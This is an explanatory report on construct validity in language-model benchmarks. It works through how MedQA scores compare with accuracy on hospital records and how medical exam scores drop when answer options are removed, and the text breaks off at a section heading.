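# Open-ended diagnostic evaluations and fragile construct claims about AI systems

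## What a construct claim is and when it is fragile

A benchmark for a large language model is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and readers often take a high score as evidence of an ability, such as medical knowledge or reasoning. An open-ended diagnostic evaluation checks whether the score supports that conclusion. The evaluator has the model produce its own answers instead of choosing from a list, and designs the test so that a failure indicates its cause.

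*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often base the claim that a model "encodes medical knowledge" on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Each item has a short description of a patient, a question and a list of possible answers. The model picks an answer, and a program checks it against the key. The score is the share of correct answers, say 80%. A researcher then treats the 80% as a sign of how much medicine the model knows, and expects the model to show that knowledge outside the exam too, for instance when it reads a real patient's record.

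A benchmark score is a count, and any claim about the model beyond that score is an inference that the counting does not justify. Alaa and colleagues compare benchmarking to psychological testing, with the model as the person tested, the benchmark as the questionnaire and the researcher's claim as the interpretation of the result. For human candidates, that interpretation has some backing, because examiners have refined the USMLE over decades by observing how people perform. People who pass have usually also spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, which a model has not. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for models as for people.

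### Constructs and construct validity

A construct claim is a statement that a system has a certain ability or trait, inferred from a test score. The term "construct" comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and intelligence are standard examples. This report applies the definition to AI systems instead of people. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and no single measurement captures its full meaning. Cronbach and Meehl use hunger as an example. An experimenter can define it as the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

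On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expectations about what someone who has the attribute will do in various situations. A system with medical knowledge, for example, should name a common disease without being given a list of options, and should still recognise the disease when the record also mentions an old knee injury. These expectations can turn out wrong, so the claim that a system has medical knowledge can be tested. One could instead define medical knowledge as the percentage of MedQA questions answered correctly, but the claim would then be true by definition and of little use to a hospital.

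Messick (1989), in *Validity*, a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, treated all evidence about what a test measures as evidence for or against the interpretation of its scores. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restated that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl likewise wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Shepard (2016) reports that the professional standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations now define validity in similar terms and tie it to the proposed use of the scores. Construct validity is therefore the degree to which the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the named construct. The same MedQA score can be good evidence that a model answers medical licensing questions well but poor evidence that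 it could manage a hospital ward.

Messick names two ways the inference goes wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. A model that knows little about doses and side effects could score high on a test of medical knowledge made up almost entirely of diagnosis questions. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct. If three of four options on a medical question are absurd, a model can find the right one by elimination. Messick calls this irrelevant easiness, and includes in it test material that some candidates already know well. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires too much reading skill.

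Removing the answer options eliminates one source of irrelevant easiness but can introduce another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on experiments with AI tools, warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. For example, a grader may score a long, confident clinical note higher than a short, correct one.

### Kinds of validity evidence

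Criterion evidence compares test scores with an outcome outside the test that represents success. For a medical benchmark, the obvious criterion is accuracy on real patients, which Alaa and colleagues approximated with hospital records. Content evidence concerns whether the questions fairly sample the field, for example whether the diseases and decisions in the benchmark resemble those that arise in a hospital.

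Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is the lack of close agreement between measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs both because every test is a "trait-method unit" whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one data set they re-examined, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only .23 to .31 and generally correlated more strongly with subtests of mental alertness, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

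Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" agreed with benchmarks labelled "reasoning" about as well as benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other. On single questions, one shared ability predicted the models' answers about as well as two separate abilities. They also sorted the benchmarks by scoring format into multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

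These results show that a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence for reasoning in particular. They do not show that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability could drive performance on most benchmarks, and their analysis does not remove its influence. The results are also a reason to test a claim in a different format before believing it, since a second multiple-choice test may reproduce any effect the multiple-choice format had on the first.

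### Two meanings of "diagnostic", and two of "open"

In this report, "diagnostic evaluation" always means a test built to find out why an AI system succeeds or fails. Dr.Spider, which has "diagnostic evaluation benchmark" in its subtitle, uses the term in this sense and tests how reliably models turn ordinary questions into database queries. Alaa and colleagues use "diagnostic reasoning" in the medical sense, for the ability to find a patient's disease, which a model may or may not have.

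In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence, but an observer notices that many students misread the questions. Their low scores may therefore reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. A test designed to separate misreading from miscalculation would be diagnostic in the evaluator's sense. A multiple-choice exam that asks students to diagnose rare diseases is not necessarily diagnostic in that sense.

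"Open" also needs care because it has two senses. An open-ended question is one asked without answer options, unlike a closed question. "Which drug should this patient receive first?" can be asked either way, and the correct answer may be the same. An open-ended task, such as "Write a care plan for this patient", has many acceptable results. GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, is open-ended only in the first sense. The model must write its own answer, but only one number is right, so a program can check it by exact matching. Grading a care plan requires criteria because there is no single right answer to match.

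Many benchmarks without answer options are closer to GSM8K than to the care plan. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that 46.4% used free responses at least in part, 38.5% used short responses of a few words, and 40.0% used multiple choice. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method. 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least some of their results, while 17.1% used a language model as judge.

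### When a claim is fragile

A fragile claim is a construct claim that fails when the test changes in a way that should not matter if the claim were true. To apply the definition, suppose that someone infers from test A that a system has a trait to a certain degree, and that an evaluator then builds test B by changing something in A. The claim is fragile under that change if both of the following hold:

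1. A system that had the trait to the degree claimed would do about as well on B as on A, after allowance for lucky guesses.
2. The system does worse on B, by more than chance and grading error can explain.

Guessing can raise a multiple-choice score substantially. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest will score about 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70). Without the options, it should score about 60%. The claim that the model knows 60% of the material therefore predicts a ten-point drop, but not a drop to 40%.

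Suppose the claim is that a model knows the standard first treatment for common illnesses, and the model scores 70% on a four-option test. The evaluator then keeps the vignettes but removes the options, uses only questions that still have one determinable answer, and accepts any recognised name for the right drug. The score drops to 40%. This drop should count against the claim, because someone who knows the treatment can name it, and a doctor at the bedside has no list to choose from. A defender could fairly reply that recognising the right drug is also a kind of knowledge, but this changes the construct, and Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data when an investigator redefines a construct after a failed prediction. The remaining claim is much weaker, namely that the model can often pick the right treatment from a short list.

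The evaluator could instead change the test by asking for each patient's disease as a billing code, in a strict machine-readable layout. Suppose the model names the disease correctly in plain prose but gets the code wrong, and its score drops sharply. The first condition fails, because an excellent physician may not know the codes either. The new test requires a skill that the claim doesn't cover, so the lower score doesn't weaken the claim about medical knowledge.

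Formatting can distort real results in this way. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On four benchmarks where models wrote their own answers and a program looked for an exact match, the rankings hardly agreed (an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the other ten shared benchmarks, the average was 0.74. The rankings probably differed because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not, so models varied in how they laid out their answers. The two studies had only three models in common, so both figures are rough, but Desai and colleagues thought the problem serious enough to drop the four benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries, so that layout errors don't lower a model's score for knowledge.

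The billing-code result would count heavily against a different claim, that the model can do the work of a hospital coder. Messick makes the same point about heavy reading demands, which distort a test of subject knowledge but belong in a test meant to predict success in a job full of reading. Fragility is therefore a property of a particular claim under a particular change. To judge a result that is said to show a model is fragile, a reader needs to know which claim and which change are meant.

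A fall in score that meets both conditions can still have several explanations, which a diagnostic evaluation is meant to distinguish. Cronbach and Meehl list three for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. In the treatment example, the options may have given hints that inflated the closed score. "Knowledge of treatments" may not be a single construct, because choosing a treatment from a list and recalling one may be separate abilities. Or the grader may have rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording, in which case the second condition was not met after all.

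A claim gains support when it still holds after the test changes, but how much depends on the change. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to predictions about similar ones. If a model scores the same after the answer options are shuffled, the claim gains a little support, and it gains more if the model can also name the treatment without being given any options.

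### How benchmark authors define what they measure

To apply the first condition, an evaluator has to know what the construct includes. Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark papers specify this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and the others from 2020 to 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

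Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. By these percentages, about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. The raw counts in the appendix differ a little (225 contested, 203 widely agreed, 27 without a definition), but by those counts too, more than half lacked an agreed definition.

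A contested definition can still be useful if the author states it, because readers can then work out which changes to the test should matter. Having no definition is worse, because a defender of the claim can answer any bad result by saying that the construct never covered it.

The benchmarks rarely met the second condition either. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, if a model scores five points lower on a changed test, readers cannot tell from the published comparison whether the difference is more than chance. Of all the benchmarks, 53.4% offered some evidence or argument for their validity.

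Commentators draw conclusions of different strength from such figures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) holds that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, concludes that scores remain useful evidence if readers consider what they measure and how the test was run. The review supports the milder view better, since an untested interpretation may still be correct. The review's numbers are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialised venues, where many medical benchmarks appear.

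## How Alaa and colleagues tested a medical benchmark against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues used the electronic records of a large academic medical centre to test whether models that do well on MedQA can apply the same knowledge to real patients. They chose MedQA because researchers use it more than any other medical benchmark. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited recent papers on medical language models tested models on benchmarks built from exams, and 40% tested them on hospital data.

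Alaa and colleagues wrote a position paper that argues for a way of working, and they describe its experiments as proofs of concept. It came out as a preprint in March 2025 and then in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where they gave a talk on it that July. The conference version, *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, has the same abstract and adds only the word "Position" to the title. The methods and scores described here come from the preprint.

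### From an exam question to a hospital case

The procedure replaces the invented patient in an exam question with real ones:

1. Take a MedQA item and separate the description of the patient from the question itself, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?"
2. Label the correct answer as a drug or a diagnosis, and translate it into a standard code (RxNorm for drugs, SNOMED for diagnoses).
3. Search the hospital's progress notes for that code in the section headed "Assessment and Plan", where physicians record what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. Keep about 10 notes for each question.
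4. Delete the plan, which could give the answer away, and put the rest of the note in place of the exam's description.
5. Ask the model the original question about the real patient.

For example, if the correct answer to an exam question is gout, the model gets about ten notes on patients whose physicians recorded a diagnosis of gout, and it has to reach that diagnosis from each note.

The paper is unclear about whether the model also saw the answer options. In the main text, Alaa and colleagues suggest that scores fell on the hospital cases because MedQA supplies answer choices that are "absent in real-world clinical reasoning", which implies that the hospital test was open-ended. In the appendix, however, they write that they paired each note with the question "and its answer choices". The appendix describes the method in more detail and is probably the better guide. If the appendix is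 right, the hospital test was also multiple-choice, so missing options cannot explain the lower scores.

Alaa and colleagues do not describe how they graded the answers either. If the test was open-ended, a grading rule that rejected "heart attack" when the answer key had "myocardial infarction" could have lowered the scores on its own.

### Three checks on MedQA

The first check, for criterion evidence, is whether success on MedQA predicts success on the hospital cases. The main text lists eight models and the appendix adds GPT-3.5, but the results cover seven. In the table below, α is a model's accuracy on the hospital cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. The last column is calculated from the other three, as the next part explains, and does not appear in the paper.

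| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α: hospital cases after a correct MedQA answer | Hospital cases after a wrong MedQA answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

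Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA. The drop ranged from 6 points for Llama 3 to 43 points for GPT-4.

For the second check, on content, Alaa and colleagues used a program to pick out medical concepts, such as diseases, drugs and laboratory tests, in the MedQA questions and the hospital notes. The notes contained far more concepts than the exam descriptions, which examiners trim to what the question needs. The researchers also had a language model sort MedQA questions, 100 inpatient notes and 100 outpatient notes into 15 kinds of task, such as diagnosis, treatment or side effects. Diagnosis made up a larger share of MedQA than of the hospital notes, and treatment made up a smaller share.

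This is good evidence that MedQA describes patients more simply than real notes do, but weaker evidence about which conditions it covers. A long note will mention more concepts than a short paragraph even if both concern the same area of medicine, so the count doesn't show which common conditions MedQA leaves out. The model also had to give each note a single main task, and progress notes often follow patients who are already being treated. Notes from a first visit might have contained more diagnosis.

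For the third check, Alaa and colleagues compared how the models ranked on the two tests. If MedQA measures medical knowledge, they argue, the models that lead on it should also lead on real cases. They are right that Llama 3 does better than GPT-4 on the hospital notes, but wrong that GPT-4 tops MedQA. In their own table, PMY MedLlama leads MedQA with 75%, four points ahead of GPT-4. The two rankings still differ, because PMY MedLlama also falls well behind Llama 3 on the hospital cases.

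### What α shows about single questions

Alaa and colleagues define their measure of prediction as

α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA).

To estimate α, they take only the MedQA questions a model answered correctly and compute the model's accuracy on the matching hospital cases. They expect α to approach 1 if the benchmark has perfect criterion validity. For PMY MedLlama, α is 45%, compared with 36% accuracy on all the hospital cases. For GPT-4, α is 29%, compared with 28%. Since α is only slightly higher, they conclude that a correct benchmark answer does not strongly predict a correct decision on a similar real case.

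The comparison understates the link, because the overall accuracy already includes the cases that α describes. It is more informative to compare the cases that follow a correct MedQA answer with those that follow a wrong one. Let M be the accuracy on MedQA, R the accuracy on all hospital cases, and β the accuracy on hospital cases after a wrong MedQA answer. If M and R cover the same questions, the law of total probability gives

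R = Mα + (1 − M)β, and therefore β = (R − Mα) / (1 − M).

For PMY MedLlama, β is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25, or 9%. The model was right on 45% of the cases that followed a correct exam answer and 9% of those that followed a wrong one, so its exam answers were quite informative about its performance on the cases. For GPT-4, β is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 26%, only slightly below its α of 29%. The other five models fall between these two.

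Rearranging the equation shows why the original comparison looks so flat:

α − R = (1 − M)(α − β).

A model that scores 75% on MedQA has 1 − M = 0.25, so the difference between α and R is only a quarter of the difference between α and β. The problem gets worse as MedQA scores rise. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) cites a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview. For such a model, α can exceed R by at most four points, however well the exam predicts the cases.

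Expecting α to approach 1 is also too demanding when the hospital cases are harder. A model cannot be right on both tests more often than it is right on the hospital cases, so α cannot exceed R/M. For PMY MedLlama, that maximum is 0.36/0.75, or 48%, and its actual α is close to it at 45%. About 94% of the hospital cases it got right matched questions it had also answered correctly on MedQA. A low α can therefore come from difficult cases or faulty answer keys, even when a model succeeds almost only on cases whose questions it answered correctly on the exam.

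These calculations assume that both accuracy columns cover the same questions, which Alaa and colleagues do not state. They may not, since only questions with a drug or diagnosis as the answer have matching notes. If PMY MedLlama had scored 65% on those questions instead of 75%, its β would be 19%. Rounding in the published figures also allows a β anywhere from 5% to 13% for PMY MedLlama, and a gap between α and β of anywhere from zero to seven points for GPT-4. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Since R is an average of α and β, β must be lower than R whenever α is higher than R, whatever the MedQA score was.

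A large gap between α and β also doesn't prove that knowledge is the link. Common diseases may be easier to recognise both in an exam and in a hospital note. If the models saw the options in both tests, they saw the same question with the same options twice, so a model that eliminated absurd options or favoured a particular one would tend to be right both times or wrong both times, regardless of the patient. Campbell and Fiske warned that two measures can correlate in this way because they share a method.

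PMY MedLlama's score of 9% may reflect this effect. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. In a closed test, the model could score 9% if it often repeated its wrong choice when only the patient changed, or if it often failed to answer. In an open-ended test, such a score would not be unusual. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

### What the ranking of seven models shows

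The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on MedQA and their accuracy on the hospital cases is about −0.03 (−0.04 with the usual correction for a tie), although Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two sets of scores as a "modest correlation". Knowing which of two models did better on MedQA would therefore not have helped predict which did better on the hospital cases.

This is compatible with the large gaps between α and β because α and β compare easy and hard questions for the same model, while the rank correlation compares different models. Llama 3 gets 56% of the hospital cases right after a correct exam answer and 39% after a wrong one. PMY MedLlama gets 45% and 9%. Both models do better on the hospital cases after a correct exam answer, but Llama 3 does better than PMY MedLlama after either kind of answer, so it scores higher overall despite its much lower exam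 score. Something other than exam knowledge must separate the two models on the notes. It could be an ability to find the relevant facts in a long text, or just a habit of answering in the expected form.

The ranking is more relevant to a hospital choosing between models, but the question-by-question result is more useful for testing a claim that a particular model knows about gout, because it shows whether success on the exam's gout question carries over to patients with gout.

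However, seven models are far too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero. If they were a random sample, a rough 95% interval would run from about −0.77 to 0.74, a range that includes strong negative and strong positive correlations. Leaving out Orpomed, which comes last on both tests, changes the correlation to about −0.65, while leaving out GPT-4 and Llama 3 instead raises it to nearly 0.5. The models are also not a random sample, and several appear from their names to be variants of Llama, so they may share strengths and weaknesses. The table does establish that a model can lead on MedQA and trail on a task built from the same answers.

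Even GPT-4's low rank is uncertain. Alaa and colleagues mention that it had a "notably high non-response rate" on the hospital notes, but they do not give the rate or say how they counted the missing answers. If they counted them as wrong, and GPT-4 left more than about 42% of the cases unanswered, then it was more accurate than Llama 3 on the cases it did answer, and ranking it first would raise the correlation to about 0.3. Missing answers would still matter to a hospital, which cannot use a system that does not respond, but a refusal to discuss a patient's record is poor evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge.

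### Whether the fall shows missing knowledge

Even a system with real medical knowledge might have scored lower on the hospital cases than on MedQA, for several reasons.

The matching is loose because a drug that appears in "Assessment and Plan" may not be the right answer to the exam's question for that patient. For example, if the question asks for the best first treatment of type 2 diabetes and the correct answer is metformin, the search could return a note on a patient with pneumonia who has taken metformin for years. A good physician asked for that patient's best next treatment might name an antibiotic, which would be scored as wrong. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity and suggest that researchers and clinicians develop a better one.

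Some cases may also have been much easier than a real decision, which would favour the models. The appendix describes the notes as missing only the plan. If that is literally true, they still included the physician's assessment, which is where a physician normally writes the diagnosis.

Alaa and colleagues don't report how physicians scored on the same notes, which would have shown how much these problems matter. If experienced doctors agreed with the key on 90% of the cases, a model's 36% would be a serious failure. If they agreed on only 50%, much of the drop in the model's score would be due to the test.

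They also give no confidence intervals and don't say how many questions they matched. Ten notes for the same question are not independent trials, because a model that has never learned about a disease is likely to fail on all ten. The precision of the scores therefore depends mostly on the number of questions. A 43-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama 3's six-point drop could be.

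If the models did answer without options, the format and the patients changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate experiment, Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA and two other benchmarks. Accuracy fell as the number rose, partly because a lucky guess became less likely. To measure the effect of the format, an evaluator has to remove the options and keep the patients the same.

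### Larger samples and newer systems

Kim and Yoon looked at many more models, though with less control over the tasks. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical performance and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with clinical performance, the highest of the 15 benchmarks. This is well above the correlation for the seven models, but within the wide interval around that estimate.

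The higher figure also needs to be read with caution. Kim and Yoon describe the studies as evaluations in real-world clinical settings, but 66% of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and more than three quarters came from written case descriptions, quizzes or specialist board exams. A correlation between MedQA and another medical exam is weak evidence about hospital work. The correlation was 0.76 for tasks taken from board exams and 0.54 for tasks based on case descriptions. Shared format doesn't fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.55 on the 25 tasks that people graded, compared with 0.60 on the 69 multiple-choice tasks. A typical task also compared only three or four models, and Kim and Yoon estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically.

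The differences between tasks may help to explain the hospital result. MedQA predicted performance well on treatment tasks (0.80) and diagnosis (0.70), but poorly on extracting information from clinical texts (0.28). To use a real progress note, a model must find the few relevant facts and then draw the medical conclusion. MedQA mainly tests the ability to draw the conclusion, so a model could lead on the exam and lose its advantage on the notes even if its medical knowledge is no worse than other models'.

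The scores in the table are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and later models score far higher on medical exams. But a gap between exams and real records has persisted in more recent tests. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and patient consultations. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models score around 92 on medical exams, but the best reached only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Because the two figures come from unmatched tasks, they cannot show, as α can, whether a model fails on the same medical facts it got right in the exam.

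AI systems have scored higher in other work with real records. In CliniCARE-Bench, published in 2026 by Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, AI agents audit 750 patient cases against clinical policies. An agent must find the evidence in the record and return one of four verdicts, two of which mean that the case cannot be decided. Sixteen systems scored between 65.3% and 76.1%. Their scores dropped by 4.8 to 14.8 points when the evaluators counted an answer as correct only if the agent had avoided forbidden shortcuts in its reasoning. Tasks that use real records thus differ greatly in difficulty, and neither 44.8% nor 76.1% represents performance on all of them.

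### Validating benchmarks or looking beyond them

Alaa and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they argue that researchers should validate each one before using it to judge models, and that each should come with a statement of the claims it supports. Each hospital would validate a public benchmark by running it alongside its own records and reporting how well the two agree, without releasing any patient data. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks, and developers could choose one endorsed by hospitals like their intended customers.

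Alaa and colleagues answer the objection that a hospital with suitable records could just test the models directly. They argue that many hospitals are reluctant to share data, and that tests made from real records involve design choices that also need validation. Their own experiment illustrates the second point. The proposal would also need an agreed way of matching exam questions to patients. Otherwise, a benchmark could rank higher at one hospital only because that hospital matched questions more loosely.

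Alaa and colleagues also consider the view that evaluators should replace fixed questions with simulated conversations, and answer that such simulations are "essentially just other forms of constructed tests". A simulated patient is indeed invented, and someone still has to show that success with it predicts success with real patients. But constructed tests can differ greatly in how much of a construct they cover, and a conversation can test whether a model asks for missing information, which a complete case description cannot.

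There is sharper disagreement about whether benchmarks can justify using a system on patients. In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a paper at ICML 2026, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that benchmarks should serve only to find promising models and never to justify deployment. They point to models that topped benchmarks but failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, and to others that scored modestly but brought clinical benefits. They call for prospective studies, which follow what happens when clinicians use a system. The conference's page for the paper has the same practical advice but a milder title, *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, and a milder abstract, in which benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness.

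This argument also applies to validated benchmarks. Even a benchmark that predicted accuracy on hospital notes almost perfectly would only predict how often a model agrees with what physicians wrote in the past. It would not show whether physicians read the model's advice, whether they can tell when it is wrong, or whether their patients recover sooner. Alaa and colleagues accept that clinical usefulness matters, but note that most researchers cannot place a model inside a health system to measure it. The two positions are compatible if hospital validation is used to support claims that a model has certain medical knowledge, and decisions to deploy the model are based on a study of its use.

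Two other proposals from 2026 concern how to support a claim about an ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Researchers would first write down which tasks make up an ability and how it should relate to other abilities. They would then build and validate a benchmark for each task, check whether the scores of many models show the expected relations, and revise the theory or the benchmarks where the two conflict. Freiesleben prefers this to requiring that an ability exist inside the model and cause its answers, which is hard to demonstrate for language models. Freiesleben also thinks that Messick's approach, which focuses on how scores are used, gives too little help in defining an ability such as reasoning.

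To apply such a network to the hospital study, Alaa and colleagues would have had to decide in advance whether medical knowledge includes the ability to read a cluttered record. If it does not, the study needed a separate measure of reading, and GPT-4's missing answers would have counted against something other than its knowledge. In the last step, when theory and scores conflict, Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. But the hospital cases are also a benchmark, and have been scrutinized less than MedQA, so this advice does not settle which of the two to doubt.

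Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a latent-variable model, which treats abilities as hidden quantities and estimates them from the pattern of scores. It represents each score as a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error specific to that test. A language model's size influences nearly every score, and Kearns argues that earlier analyses mistook size for a general ability. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model therefore includes a language model's number of parameters as an influence on each ability.

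Kearns fitted the new model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The new model gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%. Including size probably did not cause this split. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top, and an analysis of the rescaled scores without size produced almost the same result.

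The new model also predicted scores on puzzles left out of the analysis somewhat better than the leading alternative, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one set of puzzles.

The method needs far more data than any hospital study has produced, since seven models are too few to estimate several hidden abilities. Its results also depend on how varied the tests are. All 19 sets of puzzles were multiple choice, so a general skill at choosing among options would show up as part of the estimated abilities.

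## What happens when the answer choices are removed

The hospital study by Alaa and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the answer options, but a paired design can. The evaluator gives a model each question twice, once with the options and once without, and changes nothing else. Each model serves as its own control, since missing medical knowledge should lower both scores. The format gap is accuracy with the options minus accuracy without them.

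Pairing also simplifies the statistics. Questions that a model gets right both times, or wrong both times, carry no information about the effect of the format. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, therefore excludes them and compares the number of questions the model gets right only with the options to the number it gets right only without them. If the options made no difference, the two numbers would be about equal.

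### One question in both forms

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran a paired comparison on medical exam questions. One question, from a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions called MedMCQA, is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?"

In the closed form, the model receives this sentence with four options, including CRISPR. It returns a letter, and a program checks it against the key. A model that could not name any gene-editing tool unaided may still choose CRISPR by recognising it or by ruling out the other three options.

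In the open form, the model receives only the sentence. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, answered "CRISPR-Cas9". The stored answer was "CRISPR", so a program that required an exact match would have marked the response wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used a language model as the judge, and it treated the two names as the same tool.

This question also shows a weakness of just deleting the options. TALENs are gene-editing tools too, so a model that named them would be right but would not match the answer key. Such a question is underspecified without its options, and it can widen the format gap even for a model that knows the subject. Another MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which nobody can identify without seeing the statements. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report removing such items. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a medical model,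 describes removing them from MedQA when converting it to an open format.

### Twelve models on 2,576 questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. They gave all twelve models 1,273 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for USMLE preparation. They used a fourth benchmark, PubMedQA, only in its closed form. Its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so removing the answer choices would not change the task.

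Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, a drop of 31.3 points when calculated before rounding. The 95% interval for the drop, estimated by resampling the questions, is 30.1 to 32.6 points. The drop was significant for every model by McNemar's test. Lucky guesses among four options would explain only about six of the 31 points.

The table lists the models from the smallest drop to the largest. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The last column is calculated from the published totals, which include the prompts.

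| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 900 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 1,270 |
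| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 570 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 210 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored highest both with and without the answer options, and its score dropped the least when they were removed. Even so, it answered about 615 more questions correctly with the options than without them.

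Removing the options lowered the scores far more than it changed the order of the models. MedGemma 27B fell from fifth place to eighth, and Nananukul and Kejriwal write that the drop reorders the ranking, but the top four models kept their places and the rank correlation between scores with and without the options is 0.91. In the hospital study, by contrast, the correlation between exam scores and scores on real cases was about −0.03. The claim that one of these models knows more medicine than another therefore still holds fairly well without the options, but the claim that GPT-5.6 Luna knows about 90% of what these exams cover does not.

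### Small models and medical models

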